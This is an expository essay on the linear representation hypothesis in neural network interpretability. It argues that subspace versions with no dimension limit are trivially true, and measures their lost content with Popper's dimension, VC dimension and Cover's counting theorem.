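# Subspace versions of the linear representation hypothesis and the problem of unlimited dimension

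## From directions to subspaces

The linear representation hypothesis (LRH) is a family of claims about how neural networks, especially language models, encode properties of their input. In its first form, the hypothesis was that a network represents each property, such as whether a verb is plural or whether a passage is about dogs, as one direction in the space of its internal states. Some properties turned out to need more than one dimension, so researchers widened the claim from directions to subspaces, which can also be planes or flat sets of higher dimension. The wider claim is harder to refute. How much harder depends on how many dimensions a subspace may have, and the best-known statement of the claim does not limit that number.

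In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found the phrase in a 1976 paper on how people place numbers along an imagined line. They count five papers that used it up to the end of 2022, and 612 by December 2025.

### Vectors, directions and subspaces

A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, its internal state is a list of d numbers, called the activation vector. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix a point in a room, d numbers fix a point in a d-dimensional space. Activation space is the space of vectors that a network can produce at a given layer and position. It often helps to think of an activation as an arrow from the origin (where all coordinates are zero) to its point.

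A direction is the way an arrow points, whatever its length. The classic example comes from word embeddings, an earlier technique that gives each word a single fixed vector. If the arrow from "man" to "woman" is moved to start at "king", it ends near "queen", so it behaves like a gender direction. This pattern is less reliable than its fame suggests. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one.

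A linear subspace is a flat set through the origin. If the origin is a bottom corner of a room, the edge where the floor meets a wall lies along a one-dimensional subspace, and the floor lies in a two-dimensional one. A table top is flat but is not a subspace, because it misses the origin. The dimension of a subspace is written k. Every direction spans a line, which is the case k = 1, and the entire activation space is the case k = d.

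To project a vector onto a subspace is to take its shadow there, with the light falling at right angles. The point (3, 4, 5) has the shadow (3, 4, 0) on the floor, and the remainder, (0, 0, 5), is what the floor misses. In general, if b₁, …, b_k are perpendicular arrows of length one that span the subspace B, the projection of v is

v_B = (v·b₁)b₁ + … + (v·b_k)b_k,

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the products. Subtracting v_B from v leaves a vector with no component in B, which is how researchers try to erase a concept from a representation.

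A concept is a property of the input, such as grammatical number, whose encoding someone is studying. A feature is a function of the input that, under a given hypothesis, the network represents with one component of its activation.

### Probes and dictionaries

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained to read a concept from activations. If activations were dots on a sheet of paper, red for plural verbs and blue for singular ones, the probe would be a straight line between the colours. A probe has a probe vector w and a constant c, and it gives an activation h the score w·h + c.

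A probe vector can point in a different direction from the feature it detects. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with two features, "cat" and "happy". As a numerical example, suppose "cat" contributes the arrow (1, 0) and "happy" the arrow (1, 1). A text with cat-strength 2 and happy-strength 3 then has the activation (5, 3). The right probe for "cat" is (1, −1), which gives 5 − 3 = 2. This probe differs in direction from the cat arrow because it has to be perpendicular to the happy arrow.

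Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled examples or concept chosen beforehand. It is a small network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few scaled arrows from a learned dictionary, with a penalty that discourages it from using many at once. The dictionary usually has more arrows than the space has dimensions. For example, with five arrows spaced evenly around a point on a sheet of paper, any other point on the sheet can be reached by scaling and adding two neighbouring arrows. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham and colleagues (2023) applied the method to language models and found that the dictionary's arrows, called features, were easier to interpret than those from comparable methods.

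### Features as directions

The modern form of the hypothesis comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They call a representation linear if each feature i has its own direction W_i, and if several features active together with strengths x₁, x₂, … produce the activation

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

The cat-and-happy example has this form. The strengths can depend on the text in any way, however complicated, but the activation must be a linear function of the strengths.

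Elhage and colleagues expected features to be stored along directions because most of what a network layer computes is weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out such a feature in a single step. The formula also allows a network to represent more than d features. In a toy network with only two dimensions, the directions of five features formed a pentagon when each feature was inactive 90% of the time. Packing in more features than dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, because an active feature also registers weakly as any other feature whose direction is not perpendicular to its own.

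The definition requires both that each feature take up one dimension and that features combine by addition. Chris Olah, one of the 2022 authors, acknowledged in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the wording had conflated the two requirements.

Versions of the hypothesis also differ in how many features they cover. Lee and colleagues adopt a distinction between a strong version, on which all the features a network uses are directions, and a weak version, on which some are. A single good counterexample refutes the strong version. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a feature that isn't a direction was never among the "some", so Lee and colleagues question whether it deserves to be called a hypothesis.

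### The linear subspace hypothesis

A second strand of work has always allowed a concept to span more than one direction. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a "linear subspace hypothesis", according to which some linear subspace of a language model's representation space contains all the information about a given concept. The paper illustrates this with a plane whose horizontal axis encodes a verb's lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" or "go"), and whose vertical axis encodes its number ("walks" or "walk"). Projecting the plane onto the horizontal axis keeps the lemma and removes the number, unless the number can be inferred from the lemma.

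Guerner and colleagues credit the hypothesis to Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, but that paper makes a much narrower claim. It studies one concept, gender, in word embeddings, mainly a 300-dimensional set trained on Google News. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the difference vectors of ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and found that one direction accounted for most of the variation in them. They used that direction, adding that the gender subspace could have more dimensions and that their algorithms would handle the general case. They claimed that a low-dimensional subspace "captures much of the gender bias", which is much weaker than claiming that a subspace captures all the information about any concept.

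Vargas and Cotterell (2020) later introduced the name "linear subspace hypothesis" in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, for what they regarded as an untested assumption of the 2016 method. They too limited the hypothesis to gender bias. When they replaced the linear subspace with five kinds of non-linear alternative, these removed bias no better, which supports the assumption that the subspace is linear.

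The claim that the subspace contains all the information about gender has held up less well. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) could still recover gender from the distances between supposedly neutral words in debiased embeddings, so debiasing had not removed everything the embeddings encoded about gender. A supporter of the subspace hypothesis can reply that the subspace was too small and that a larger one would have captured the rest.

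### Why one direction was too few

The days of the week made the question of dimension pressing. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that some language models place the seven days in calendar order around a circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) confirmed this arrangement in *Spokes, not a Ring*, but argued that it behaves like seven separate points rather than a continuous circle.

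Placing the days of the week so that all neighbouring days are adjacent takes two coordinates. The week has seven pairs of neighbouring days, counting Sunday and Monday, but seven points on a line have only six pairs of neighbours. Any order along a line therefore separates at least one pair of neighbouring days. The usual order separates Sunday and Monday, which fall at opposite ends.

Squashing the circle flat does not help. Put Monday at the top of a circle of radius 1, space the other days evenly at steps of about 51 degrees, and keep only the height:

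| Day | Height |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

Adjacent days now stay fairly close, but six of the seven days have merged into pairs. Telling Tuesday from Sunday, for example, requires the horizontal coordinate.

Engels and colleagues treat the circle of days as one two-dimensional feature, which they still regard as linear because it lies within a low-dimensional subspace. Counting seven features, one direction per day, would fit the 2022 formulation, but it would make the calendar order a coincidence, because seven unrelated directions could sit in any order. Linearity itself does not favour single directions either, since an invertible linear map carries lines to lines and k-dimensional subspaces to k-dimensional subspaces, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis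 Needs a Group Action*.

### Three claims under one name

Yao and colleagues go on to argue that the LRH is several hypotheses, and that evidence for one may be no evidence for another. Where dimension is concerned, three claims need separate treatment:

- The *storage claim*: some subspace holds all the information that the activation has about a concept, whatever it takes to read that information out.
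- The *linear-readout claim*: a linear function of the activation recovers the concept's value.
- The *composition claim*: features combine by addition, and their intensity corresponds to scaling, so that a feature at double strength contributes an arrow of double length.

If w·h gives a concept's value without error, the line along w stores all the information about that value. But a subspace can also store a value that no linear readout recovers exactly, and a model trained on move records of the board game Othello is probably an example. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes trained to tell black discs from white ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99%. Suppose the horizontal coordinate of a plane is +1 for mine and −1 for yours, and the vertical coordinate is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Black discs then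 occupy two opposite corners of a square and white discs the other two. A disc's position in the plane determines its colour, but no straight line separates the black discs from the white ones.

Composition does not guarantee linear readout either. For example, three features can be represented by arrows of equal length in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, with only one feature active at a time. The resulting vector determines which feature is active and how strongly. But the three arrows add up to zero, so the values a linear function assigns to them must also add up to zero. No linear function can therefore return 1 for the first arrow and 0 for the other two.

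Garg and colleagues worked out how large this gap becomes for a layer that represents m features by addition, with at most s of them active at once. If decoding can be non-linear, on the order of s log(m/s) dimensions are enough. If decoding must be linear, the layer needs at least on the order of (s²/log s) log(m/s) dimensions, and on the order of s² log m are enough. If s grows tenfold, the required number of dimensions grows roughly tenfold with non-linear decoding and several times more than that with linear decoding.

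A probe can also recover a concept's value when composition fails. If a concept with value x produces the activation (x, x²), a probe can read x exactly from the first coordinate, but doubling x does not double the activation.

All three claims are about what an activation contains. Lee and colleagues stress that whether the network uses this content is a separate question, which probing alone cannot settle.

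The subspaces that Guerner and colleagues fitted for verbal number had one dimension, and the weekday circle spans two. The storage claim, as worded, sets no upper limit. Another concept might take three dimensions, or thirty, and in the embeddings that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied, a concept's subspace could have all 300 dimensions and so be the whole space.

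## Why a subspace claim without a dimension limit can be empty

A subspace with all 300 dimensions contains all the information those embeddings have about gender. It also contains all their information about colour, tense and everything else, and this would be true even if we replaced the embeddings with random numbers. The claim "some subspace holds all the information about the concept" is therefore true of every network and every concept, whatever the activations are, so it cannot describe how a particular network works.

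### The argument in steps

Let h be an activation and h_S its projection onto a subspace S. The storage claim for S is that if any calculation, however complicated, gets the concept's value from h, then some calculation gets it equally well from h_S.

1. Suppose S lies inside a larger subspace T. Projecting h_T onto S gives h_S, just as the shadow on a floor determines the shadow on one edge of the floor. Anyone who has h_T can compute h_S, and with it whatever h_S reveals. So T stores at least as much as S.
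2. The whole activation space contains every subspace, and projecting h onto it leaves h unchanged. So the whole space stores everything that h does.
3. For any concept and any network, then, at least one subspace qualifies.

These steps don't depend on training, so they hold even for a network with random weights. They also hold for a concept that the activations carry no information about. If a model's activations carry no information about the weather on the day someone wrote the text, the whole space still contains all the information they have about it, because they have none.

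Step 2 is enough to make the existence claim true. Step 1 shows that each extra dimension makes the claim easier to satisfy, so a supporter of the gender subspace can always answer Gonen and Goldberg by proposing a larger one.

Guerner and colleagues turned the storage claim into two conditions, both of which the whole space meets. They measure in bits how much information an activation carries about a concept. Projecting onto the subspace must lose less than some small amount ε of that information, and the remainder, after subtracting the projection, must carry less than ε. Projecting onto the whole space loses nothing, and the remainder is always zero, a constant that carries no information. Guerner and colleagues saw that these conditions ignore what else a subspace holds, so they added two more.

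A search can also unintentionally end at the whole space. In one version of Guerner and colleagues' lemma-and-number plane, the model uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, so the lemma determines the number. Erasing the number axis therefore leaves all 0.88 bits of information about number, and only erasing the entire plane removes them. Guerner and colleagues avoid this by calculating the information as if the two axes varied independently.

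### A space with four dimensions

An imaginary network has activations with four coordinates. The first two place the day of the week on a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and the other days following at equal steps. The third is 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular. The fourth is 1 for the past tense and 0 for the present. "The dogs barked on Tuesday" has the activation (0.62, 0.78, 1, 1).

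The plane spanned by axes 1 and 2 stores the weekday. The three-dimensional subspace spanned by axes 1, 2 and 3 also stores the weekday, along with number, and so does the whole space. Reporting only that "a subspace" stores the weekday does not distinguish among these three.

Now take a made-up concept: the sentence is plural or past, but not both. The third and fourth coordinates determine the answer, so the whole space stores it. But no linear function can read it. Such a function multiplies the four coordinates by weights w₁ to w₄ and adds a constant. For sentences about Tuesday, the constant and the two weekday terms add up to a fixed number, a, which leaves these scores:

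| Sentence | Coordinates 3 and 4 | Plural or past, but not both? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog barks on Tuesday | 0, 0 | No | a |
| The dogs bark on Tuesday | 1, 0 | Yes | a + w₃ |
| The dog barked on Tuesday | 0, 1 | Yes | a + w₄ |
| The dogs barked on Tuesday | 1, 1 | No | a + w₃ + w₄ |

The two "yes" scores add up to 2a + w₃ + w₄, and so do the two "no" scores. If both "yes" scores were above some threshold and both "no" scores below it, the "yes" sum would be larger. Every linear classifier therefore gets at least one of the four sentences wrong. The non-linear formula h₃ + h₄ − 2h₃h₄, where h₃ and h₄ are the last two coordinates, gives 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

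Extra dimensions don't help here, because the linear function could already use all four coordinates. So the argument defeats the storage claim but not the linear-readout claim, which can still be false of a network when k = d.

In real networks, a linear probe can miss most of the answers that the hidden states contain. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a small transformer (the usual architecture for language models) on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. They replaced the linear output layer with a small non-linear network, which reached about 95% accuracy on validation problems. A linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. The whole space must have held the answers, since the output network got them from there. In some training runs the model arranged its numbers in a circle, and the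 linear probe succeeded in all of those runs and no others.

The readout claim also limits how many concepts can fit into a space. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) proves that if linear probes classify m concepts correctly in every combination of their values, the space has at least m dimensions. For example, a two-dimensional space cannot fit three yes-or-no concepts. Each probe is a straight line across the plane, and three lines cut it into at most seven pieces, but the concepts have eight combinations. Storage has no such limit, since eight separate points in the plane would store all three concepts.

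The composition claim does not escape the argument. Once features can have several dimensions, the additive formula becomes

h = f₁ + f₂ + …,

where each feature's contribution stays within its own subspace. Nothing in the formula stops someone from choosing a single feature that fills the whole space and setting f₁ = h. The sum then has one term and is true by definition.

Suppose the last two coordinates of plural past sentences in the imaginary network were (5, −3). Number and tense would no longer combine by addition, because adding the plural contribution (1, 0) to the past contribution (0, 1) gives (1, 1). But a single four-dimensional feature called "weekday, number and tense", with one value for each of the 28 combinations, would still fit the formula perfectly. It would also scale correctly if its intensity were defined as the length of h, since doubling the intensity would then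 double the length. Engels and colleagues rule out this kind of solution by not counting a feature that splits into independent parts.

### Published versions at k = d

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives an often-cited subspace version. It concerns counterfactual pairs, such as "king" and "queen", whose words differ only in the concept in question. Lee and colleagues summarise it as the claim that "all pairs belong to a shared subspace". This wording allows k = d, where the subspace is the whole space, so the claim is true of any set of pairs.

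The linear representation hypothesis was originally narrower than its subspace versions. Veitch's 2023 talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* introduced it as the king-and-queen pattern from word embeddings, in which one direction corresponds to the concept. This fixes the subspace's dimension k at 1, so the whole space no longer qualifies.

The four-dimensional example shows how much the paraphrase lets through. Changing a singular sentence to a plural one always adds (0, 0, 1, 0), so number passes the narrow version. For "plural or past, but not both", there are four ways to turn a "no" into a "yes":

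- make a singular present sentence plural, which adds (0, 0, 1, 0)
- make a singular present sentence past, which adds (0, 0, 0, 1)
- make a plural past sentence singular, which adds (0, 0, −1, 0)
- make a plural past sentence present, which adds (0, 0, 0, −1)

All four arrows lie in the plane of axes 3 and 4, so they share a two-dimensional subspace. But no two point the same way, and no single direction represents the concept.

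Park and colleagues' main result also depends on having one direction. In its last layer, a language model gives each possible next word y the score h·u_y, where u_y is a vector belonging to that word. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the words' probabilities:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h·(u_queen − u_king).

If the difference vectors of all such pairs point the same way, that direction is a linear probe for the gender of the next word. But we can't derive such a probe just from knowing that the difference vectors lie somewhere in the whole space. Lee and colleagues add that Park and colleagues' guarantees cover only the last layer.

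Later restatements differ on whether they limit the dimension. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) keeps the limit by specifying "directions (i.e., one-dimensional subspaces)". A survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), uses "directions or subspace" and gives no dimension in its definition.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines the linear representation hypothesis as the view that "information is encoded in linear subspaces of a neural network". This wording requires only that a subspace contain the information and sets no limit on its dimension, so the whole space satisfies it. The paper attributes the view to Alain and Bengio, whose linear probes test the stronger claim that the information can be read out linearly.

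The missing dimension limit matters in this paper because Sutter and colleagues contrast the linear hypothesis with a non-linear one, which allows information to lie in "arbitrary non-linear subspaces". Any curved surface in activation space lies within the whole space. If the whole space counts as a linear subspace that encodes the information, then any information encoded non-linearly is also encoded linearly, and the two hypotheses are no longer alternatives.

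Lee and colleagues' own proposal is much harder to satisfy. They want five things fixed before anyone calls a feature linearly represented: the model, the layer, the feature, the distribution of inputs, and a tolerance ε for error under a chosen loss. The feature is then linearly represented if, for some matrix W and vector b, Wh + b predicts the feature's value with an average loss of at most ε. A second part of the definition covers whether the model uses the representation.

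This is a linear-readout claim. It includes no subspace and no explicit limit on W, but it can still be false even when W can use all d dimensions. If the 28 kinds of sentence in the example are equally common, the best linear classifier gets "plural or past, but not both" wrong 25% of the time. At a tolerance of 10%, the concept is not linearly represented.

A careless choice of tolerance or feature can make even this definition empty. At a tolerance of 25%, the same concept passes. At 50%, every yes-or-no concept passes, because always guessing the more common answer is wrong at most half the time. The definition also allows features whose values are vectors, so someone could choose the activation itself as the feature and a W that leaves it unchanged, which would give zero loss in every network.

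A large W does not guarantee success when the target is a less convenient vector. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and colleagues, who tried to use a linear map to predict one word's vector from that of a related word, such as a capital's from its country's. This tended to work for relations whose words often occur together in the training data and to fail for rarer relations.

Yao and colleagues treat a k-dimensional feature as a point in a Grassmannian, the set of all k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space. Specifying one of these subspaces takes k(d − k) numbers. In four dimensions, a line takes three numbers and a plane takes four. When k = d, the only such subspace is the whole space, so it takes no numbers to specify and the answer is the same for every network.

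Yao and colleagues' framework also helps to explain why the dimension k matters. They argue that a claim about a representation should remain true under any change of coordinates that merely redescribes it. If every invertible linear map counts as a redescription, any subspace can be turned into any other of the same dimension, so dimension is the only property of a single subspace that is preserved. A claim that leaves k unspecified therefore has no content about the subspace by itself. Its content has to come from how the subspace relates to something else, such as the concept's values or another concept's subspace.

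Saurez and colleagues' central theorem, Invariant Subspace Necessity, concerns features that a model passes on through a linear interface, such as the layer that turns activations into word scores. They conclude that each such feature has a subspace, the same in every context, that always contains the part of the activation relevant to the feature. The theorem sets no upper limit on the subspace's dimension, so the whole activation space qualifies, because it is the same in every context and contains every part of every activation. The theorem's only substantive claim is its premise that some linear function of the activation gives the feature's value, which is a linear-readout claim.

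The proof does not limit the dimension either. It splits each activation into a relevant part and a remainder perpendicular to w, the vector that reads the feature. This split is not unique, although Saurez and colleagues say it is. In the four-dimensional example, w = (0, 0, 1, 0) reads whether a sentence is plural. The activation (0.62, 0.78, 1, 1) splits into the relevant part (0, 0, 1, 0) and the remainder (0.62, 0.78, 0, 1). It also splits into itself and the remainder (0, 0, 0, 0), which is perpendicular to every vector. The relevant parts span a line if every activation is split the first way, and the whole space if every activation is split the second way.

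Requiring the relevant part to be parallel to w would fix this and show that one dimension is enough for one linear readout. In an appendix, Saurez and colleagues do state a limit of K − 1 dimensions for a feature with K linearly separable values, which gives one dimension for a yes-or-no feature. They leave open when a feature takes one direction and when it takes several.

No one seems to have published the triviality objection as a single argument, but its parts appear in several papers. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) come closest to stating it in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*. They note that, by their definitions, any subspace can count as a concept subspace, and that no subspace contains more linearly decodable information than the whole space. They use these points to set up a measuring scheme, not to argue against the hypothesis.

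Two of the scheme's measures, retention and leakage, still illustrate the problem. Retention is how well a classifier does when trained on the subspace, and leakage is how well one does when trained on what lies outside it. The whole space gets the best possible result on both, since no subspace retains more and nothing lies outside it to leak. Naowarat and colleagues have two further measures, for information about other concepts, on which the whole space does badly.

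Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is nearly impossible to refute, and their objection also applies to the unlimited storage claim. Similarly, Sutter and colleagues prove that a popular method for matching networks to algorithms becomes trivial if its maps can be arbitrarily non-linear.

### What "low-dimensional" commits a claim to

Many authors, including Bolukbasi and colleagues and Engels and colleagues, specified a low-dimensional subspace, so a defender can fairly say that they never meant the whole space. But because "subspace" alone sets no limit on dimension, the content of the claim then depends on what "low" means, and the word is often used without a number.

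*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for locating concepts with many values, such as animals, countries and years. It does limit the dimension, by assuming that each concept has a "low-dimensional structure of dimensionality r, where r < d". But this condition excludes only the whole space, so in a model with 4,000 dimensions, a subspace with 3,999 would pass. Appapogu and colleagues don't set a stricter limit because the dimension of a concept is generally unknown in advance and probably varies from one concept to another. To exclude subspaces that are too large, they rely on a separate requirement that the representation capture only the target concept.

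Letting the number vary from concept to concept is risky, however. Compare two claims:

- Every concept has a subspace of at most three dimensions that stores it.
- Every concept has a subspace of some number of dimensions that stores it.

The second claim is true of every network, because the number can always be d. A defender who starts with the first claim but raises the limit whenever a concept needs more dimensions ends up with the second. The weekday circle could count as evidence against the claim when it covered all features and limited each to one dimension.

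A limit can also depend on the concept, as long as the rule is set before the search begins. Guerner and colleagues allow n − 1 dimensions for a concept with n values, so the seven weekdays get six dimensions, three times as many as the circle occupies. In distributed alignment search, the researcher chooses the dimension k before each experiment, but can still try k = 3 after k = 2 has failed.

Naowarat and colleagues looked for a subspace that stores speaker identity in HuBERT, a speech model. A 40-dimensional subspace fitted to 40 speakers did poorly on 40 new ones. When they fitted the subspace to 1,172 speakers and raised its dimension in stages to 700, retention and leakage steadily improved, but the subspace also contained more and more information about which speech sounds the person was making. They concluded that speaker identity is hard to fit into a compact subspace. If they had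 accepted a subspace of any dimension, the larger ones would have looked like a success.

Even a small k may not determine which subspace holds the concept. Naowarat and colleagues used two methods to fit gender subspaces in BERT, a text model. Each method produced a one-dimensional subspace from which a classifier could recover gender as well as from the full representation. But one subspace left a great deal of information about gender outside it, so the two lines were different even though both fit the claim that a line stores gender.

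A k-dimensional object may also succeed for reasons other than its k directions. Appapogu and colleagues tested ten methods by steering, which means altering a model's activations to change what it writes. Affine subspaces, which need not pass through the origin, steered more reliably than single directions or linear subspaces. Much of the advantage came from where the affine subspace was placed rather than from the directions it spanned.

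Taken literally, the storage claim is close to empty even at k = 1. Guerner and colleagues point out that a model has one activation for each possible text, so its activations can in principle be listed, even though there are infinitely many. Two different activations have the same projection onto a line only if the line is perpendicular to their difference. The pairs of activations can also be listed, so ruling out the perpendicular lines for every pair still leaves almost all lines. On almost any line, then, each activation has a different projection, and an enormous lookup table could recover the activation from its projection.

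In the four-dimensional example, projecting an activation onto the line along (0.98, 0.17, 3, 6) keeps enough information to recover the weekday, the grammatical number, the tense, and whether the sentence is plural or past but not both. The dot product of the activation with this vector is a number between −1 and 1 that is different for each weekday, plus 3 if the sentence is plural, plus 6 if it is past. The 28 kinds of sentence therefore get 28 different scores.

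Reading the day from this line requires more precision than reading it from the circle. Neighbouring days are 0.87 apart on the circle, but the projections of Thursday and Friday onto the line are only 0.02 apart, so a little noise would make them indistinguishable. A limit on dimension therefore gives the storage claim content only when combined with a limit on the readout's complexity or precision.

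## How much content is lost with each added dimension

A subspace claim loses content gradually as the number of dimensions it allows grows from one to that of the whole space, and we can measure the loss from each added dimension. In a 300-dimensional space, a claim that allows a concept's subspace to have 299 dimensions is barely more informative than one that allows all 300.

### Popper's dimension of a theory

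The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be refutable, and in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) he proposed a way to compare how testable theories are. A theory's dimension, in his sense, is the largest number of observations that can never be enough to refute it. If no two observations can refute a theory but some set of three can, its dimension is 2. Theories with a lower dimension are easier to test.

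One subspace version of the hypothesis is that the difference vectors of all gender pairs, such as "queen" minus "king", lie in one k-dimensional subspace. Any k vectors lie in some k-dimensional subspace, so k pairs can never refute this claim, but k + 1 pairs can if their difference vectors are linearly independent. The claim's dimension in Popper's sense is therefore k. In a 300-dimensional space, refutation takes at least two pairs when k = 1 and at least 300 when k = 299, and it is impossible when k = 300. The ten pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues used could not have refuted the claim for any k of 10 or more.

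### The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension

Statistical learning theory has a similar measure for sets of classifiers. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a set is the largest number n for which some n points can be labelled "plus" or "minus" in every possible way, with each labelling matched by a classifier in the set. Straight lines in a plane can match all eight labellings of a triangle's corners, but there is no set of four points for which they can match every labelling. In a square, for example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The VC dimension of straight lines in a plane is therefore 3. For linear classifiers with a constant term (a "bias") in k dimensions, it is k + 1, so each added dimension lets the linear-readout claim hold for one more example, however the examples are labelled.

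Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, found that the two measures differ for these classifiers. Popper's dimension is 2 regardless of how many dimensions the space has, because no linear classifier can separate three points on a line labelled plus, minus, plus. Their example is the theory that a plane can separate women from men by weight, height and waist size. A woman of 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm, a man of 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm, and a woman of 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm would refute it, because the man lies exactly halfway between the two women. Adding more measurements would not save the theory if the man were also halfway between the women on those.

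The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the classifiers can match under every labelling. Popper's dimension is one less than the size of the smallest set that they can fail to match. By Popper's measure, the linear-readout claim loses no content as k grows. No linear readout could match "plural or past, but not both" on the four sentences, and none could in 4,000 dimensions either, provided the sentences' activations still formed a square.

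Such well-placed points are rare, though, and Corfield and colleagues note that measurements of limited precision can't show that three points lie exactly on a line. If we ignore such cases, the two dimensions agree for linear classifiers. Corfield and colleagues consider whether Popper simply made a mistake when he gave the theory that planets move in ellipses a dimension of 5, since three positions on a straight line would already refute it. On their more charitable reading, Popper was thinking of a researcher who looks for the second woman, while VC theory deals with data that nobody chose. In interpretability, a researcher who writes test sentences to break a hypothesis is in the first situation, and one who trains a probe on a ready-made dataset is in the second.

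### Counting the labellings that a linear classifier can fit

The VC dimension marks the point where a classifier stops fitting everything. It gives no idea of how quickly content builds up beyond that point. The information theorist Thomas Cover answered this in 1965 by counting labellings, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. The points must be in general position, which here means no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. For n such points in k dimensions, the number of labellings that a linear classifier with a bias can fit is

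2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, k)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a.

The proof adds one point at a time. Every labelling that fits the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if a separating boundary can pass through the new point, since a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so the number of labellings that extend in both ways equals the count for one dimension fewer. For example, six points have 32 fitting labellings in a plane and 12 on a line, so seven points in a plane have 32 + 12 = 44.

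Seven points have 128 labellings in all:

| Dimensions k | Labellings that fit | Labellings ruled out | Share of fitting labellings that leave an eighth point open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 114 | 14% |
| 2 | 44 | 84 | 32% |
| 3 | 84 | 44 | 52% |
| 4 | 114 | 14 | 74% |
| 5 | 126 | 2 | 90% |
| 6 | 128 | 0 | 98% |

The third column gives the content of the claim that some linear classifier fits. Going from two dimensions to three removes the most content, 40 labellings, and by k = 5 almost none is left.

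Suppose the seven points in the second row are the days of the week on their circle. Of the 44 labellings, 42 separate a run of neighbouring days from the rest, since a run can have six lengths and seven starting days. The other two put all the days on one side. A linear probe on the plane can therefore pick out the weekend but not the set of Monday, Wednesday and Friday. In six dimensions, which is what Guerner and colleagues' rule of n − 1 allows for the days of the week, a probe can pick out any set of days if the seven points are in general position, so its success with the weekend would be no evidence of how the network arranges the week.

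A claim about order rules out far more than a claim about labels. *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space* (Cover, 1967) counts the orders in which points can fall when projected onto a single direction. In a plane, the order changes only when the direction becomes perpendicular to a line through two of the points. Seven points have 21 pairs, and a full turn passes each perpendicular twice, so at most 42 of the 5,040 possible orders can occur. That is under 1%, compared with 34% for labellings. At k = 6, however, a claim about order also rules out nothing, because seven points in general position can fall in any order.

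### Few examples in a wide layer

In a layer with 4,000 dimensions, a linear probe can fit every labelling of 4,001 activations in general position, and half of all labellings of 8,002. It could therefore reach perfect accuracy on a training set of a few thousand examples even if someone had assigned the labels by tossing a coin.

Probes are often trained on fewer examples than the activations have dimensions. *Before the Choice* (2026), which looks for signs that a language model represents options it has not yet chosen, trained one probe on 2,625 examples with 5,376-dimensional activations. Too few examples can also hide a concept that is there. In another of the paper's experiments, a control score rose from 0.394 to 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 examples to 852, so a low score at the smaller size would have been poor evidence that the information was missing.

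Real activations are usually not in general position, so the layer's width overestimates how much a probe can fit. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends Cover's count to data concentrated on smaller sets. If each data point is a sum of at most s vectors from a dictionary, the data lie on many s-dimensional subspaces, and the count depends on s and on how these subspaces are arranged, not on the width of the surrounding space. For data on curved surfaces, the number of possible labellings grows with the number of directions the surfaces spread into. The relevant dimension is therefore the number of dimensions the activations actually span, which a researcher has to measure.

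### Held-out examples and random labels

The usual safeguard is to test the probe on examples held out of training. When seven points in six dimensions fit a labelling, an eighth point could nearly always take either label (last column of the table), so the fit alone predicts almost nothing. If the probe still labels new points correctly, the activations must relate to the labels in some regular way.

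Training a probe on shuffled labels gives a baseline for its accuracy. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 language models to sort the evidence supplied to a model into three classes. Accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 with the real labels and about 0.33, or chance, with shuffled ones. But a full shuffle destroys every pattern in the labels, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels is bound to fail on new examples, and the comparison adds little to the held-out test.

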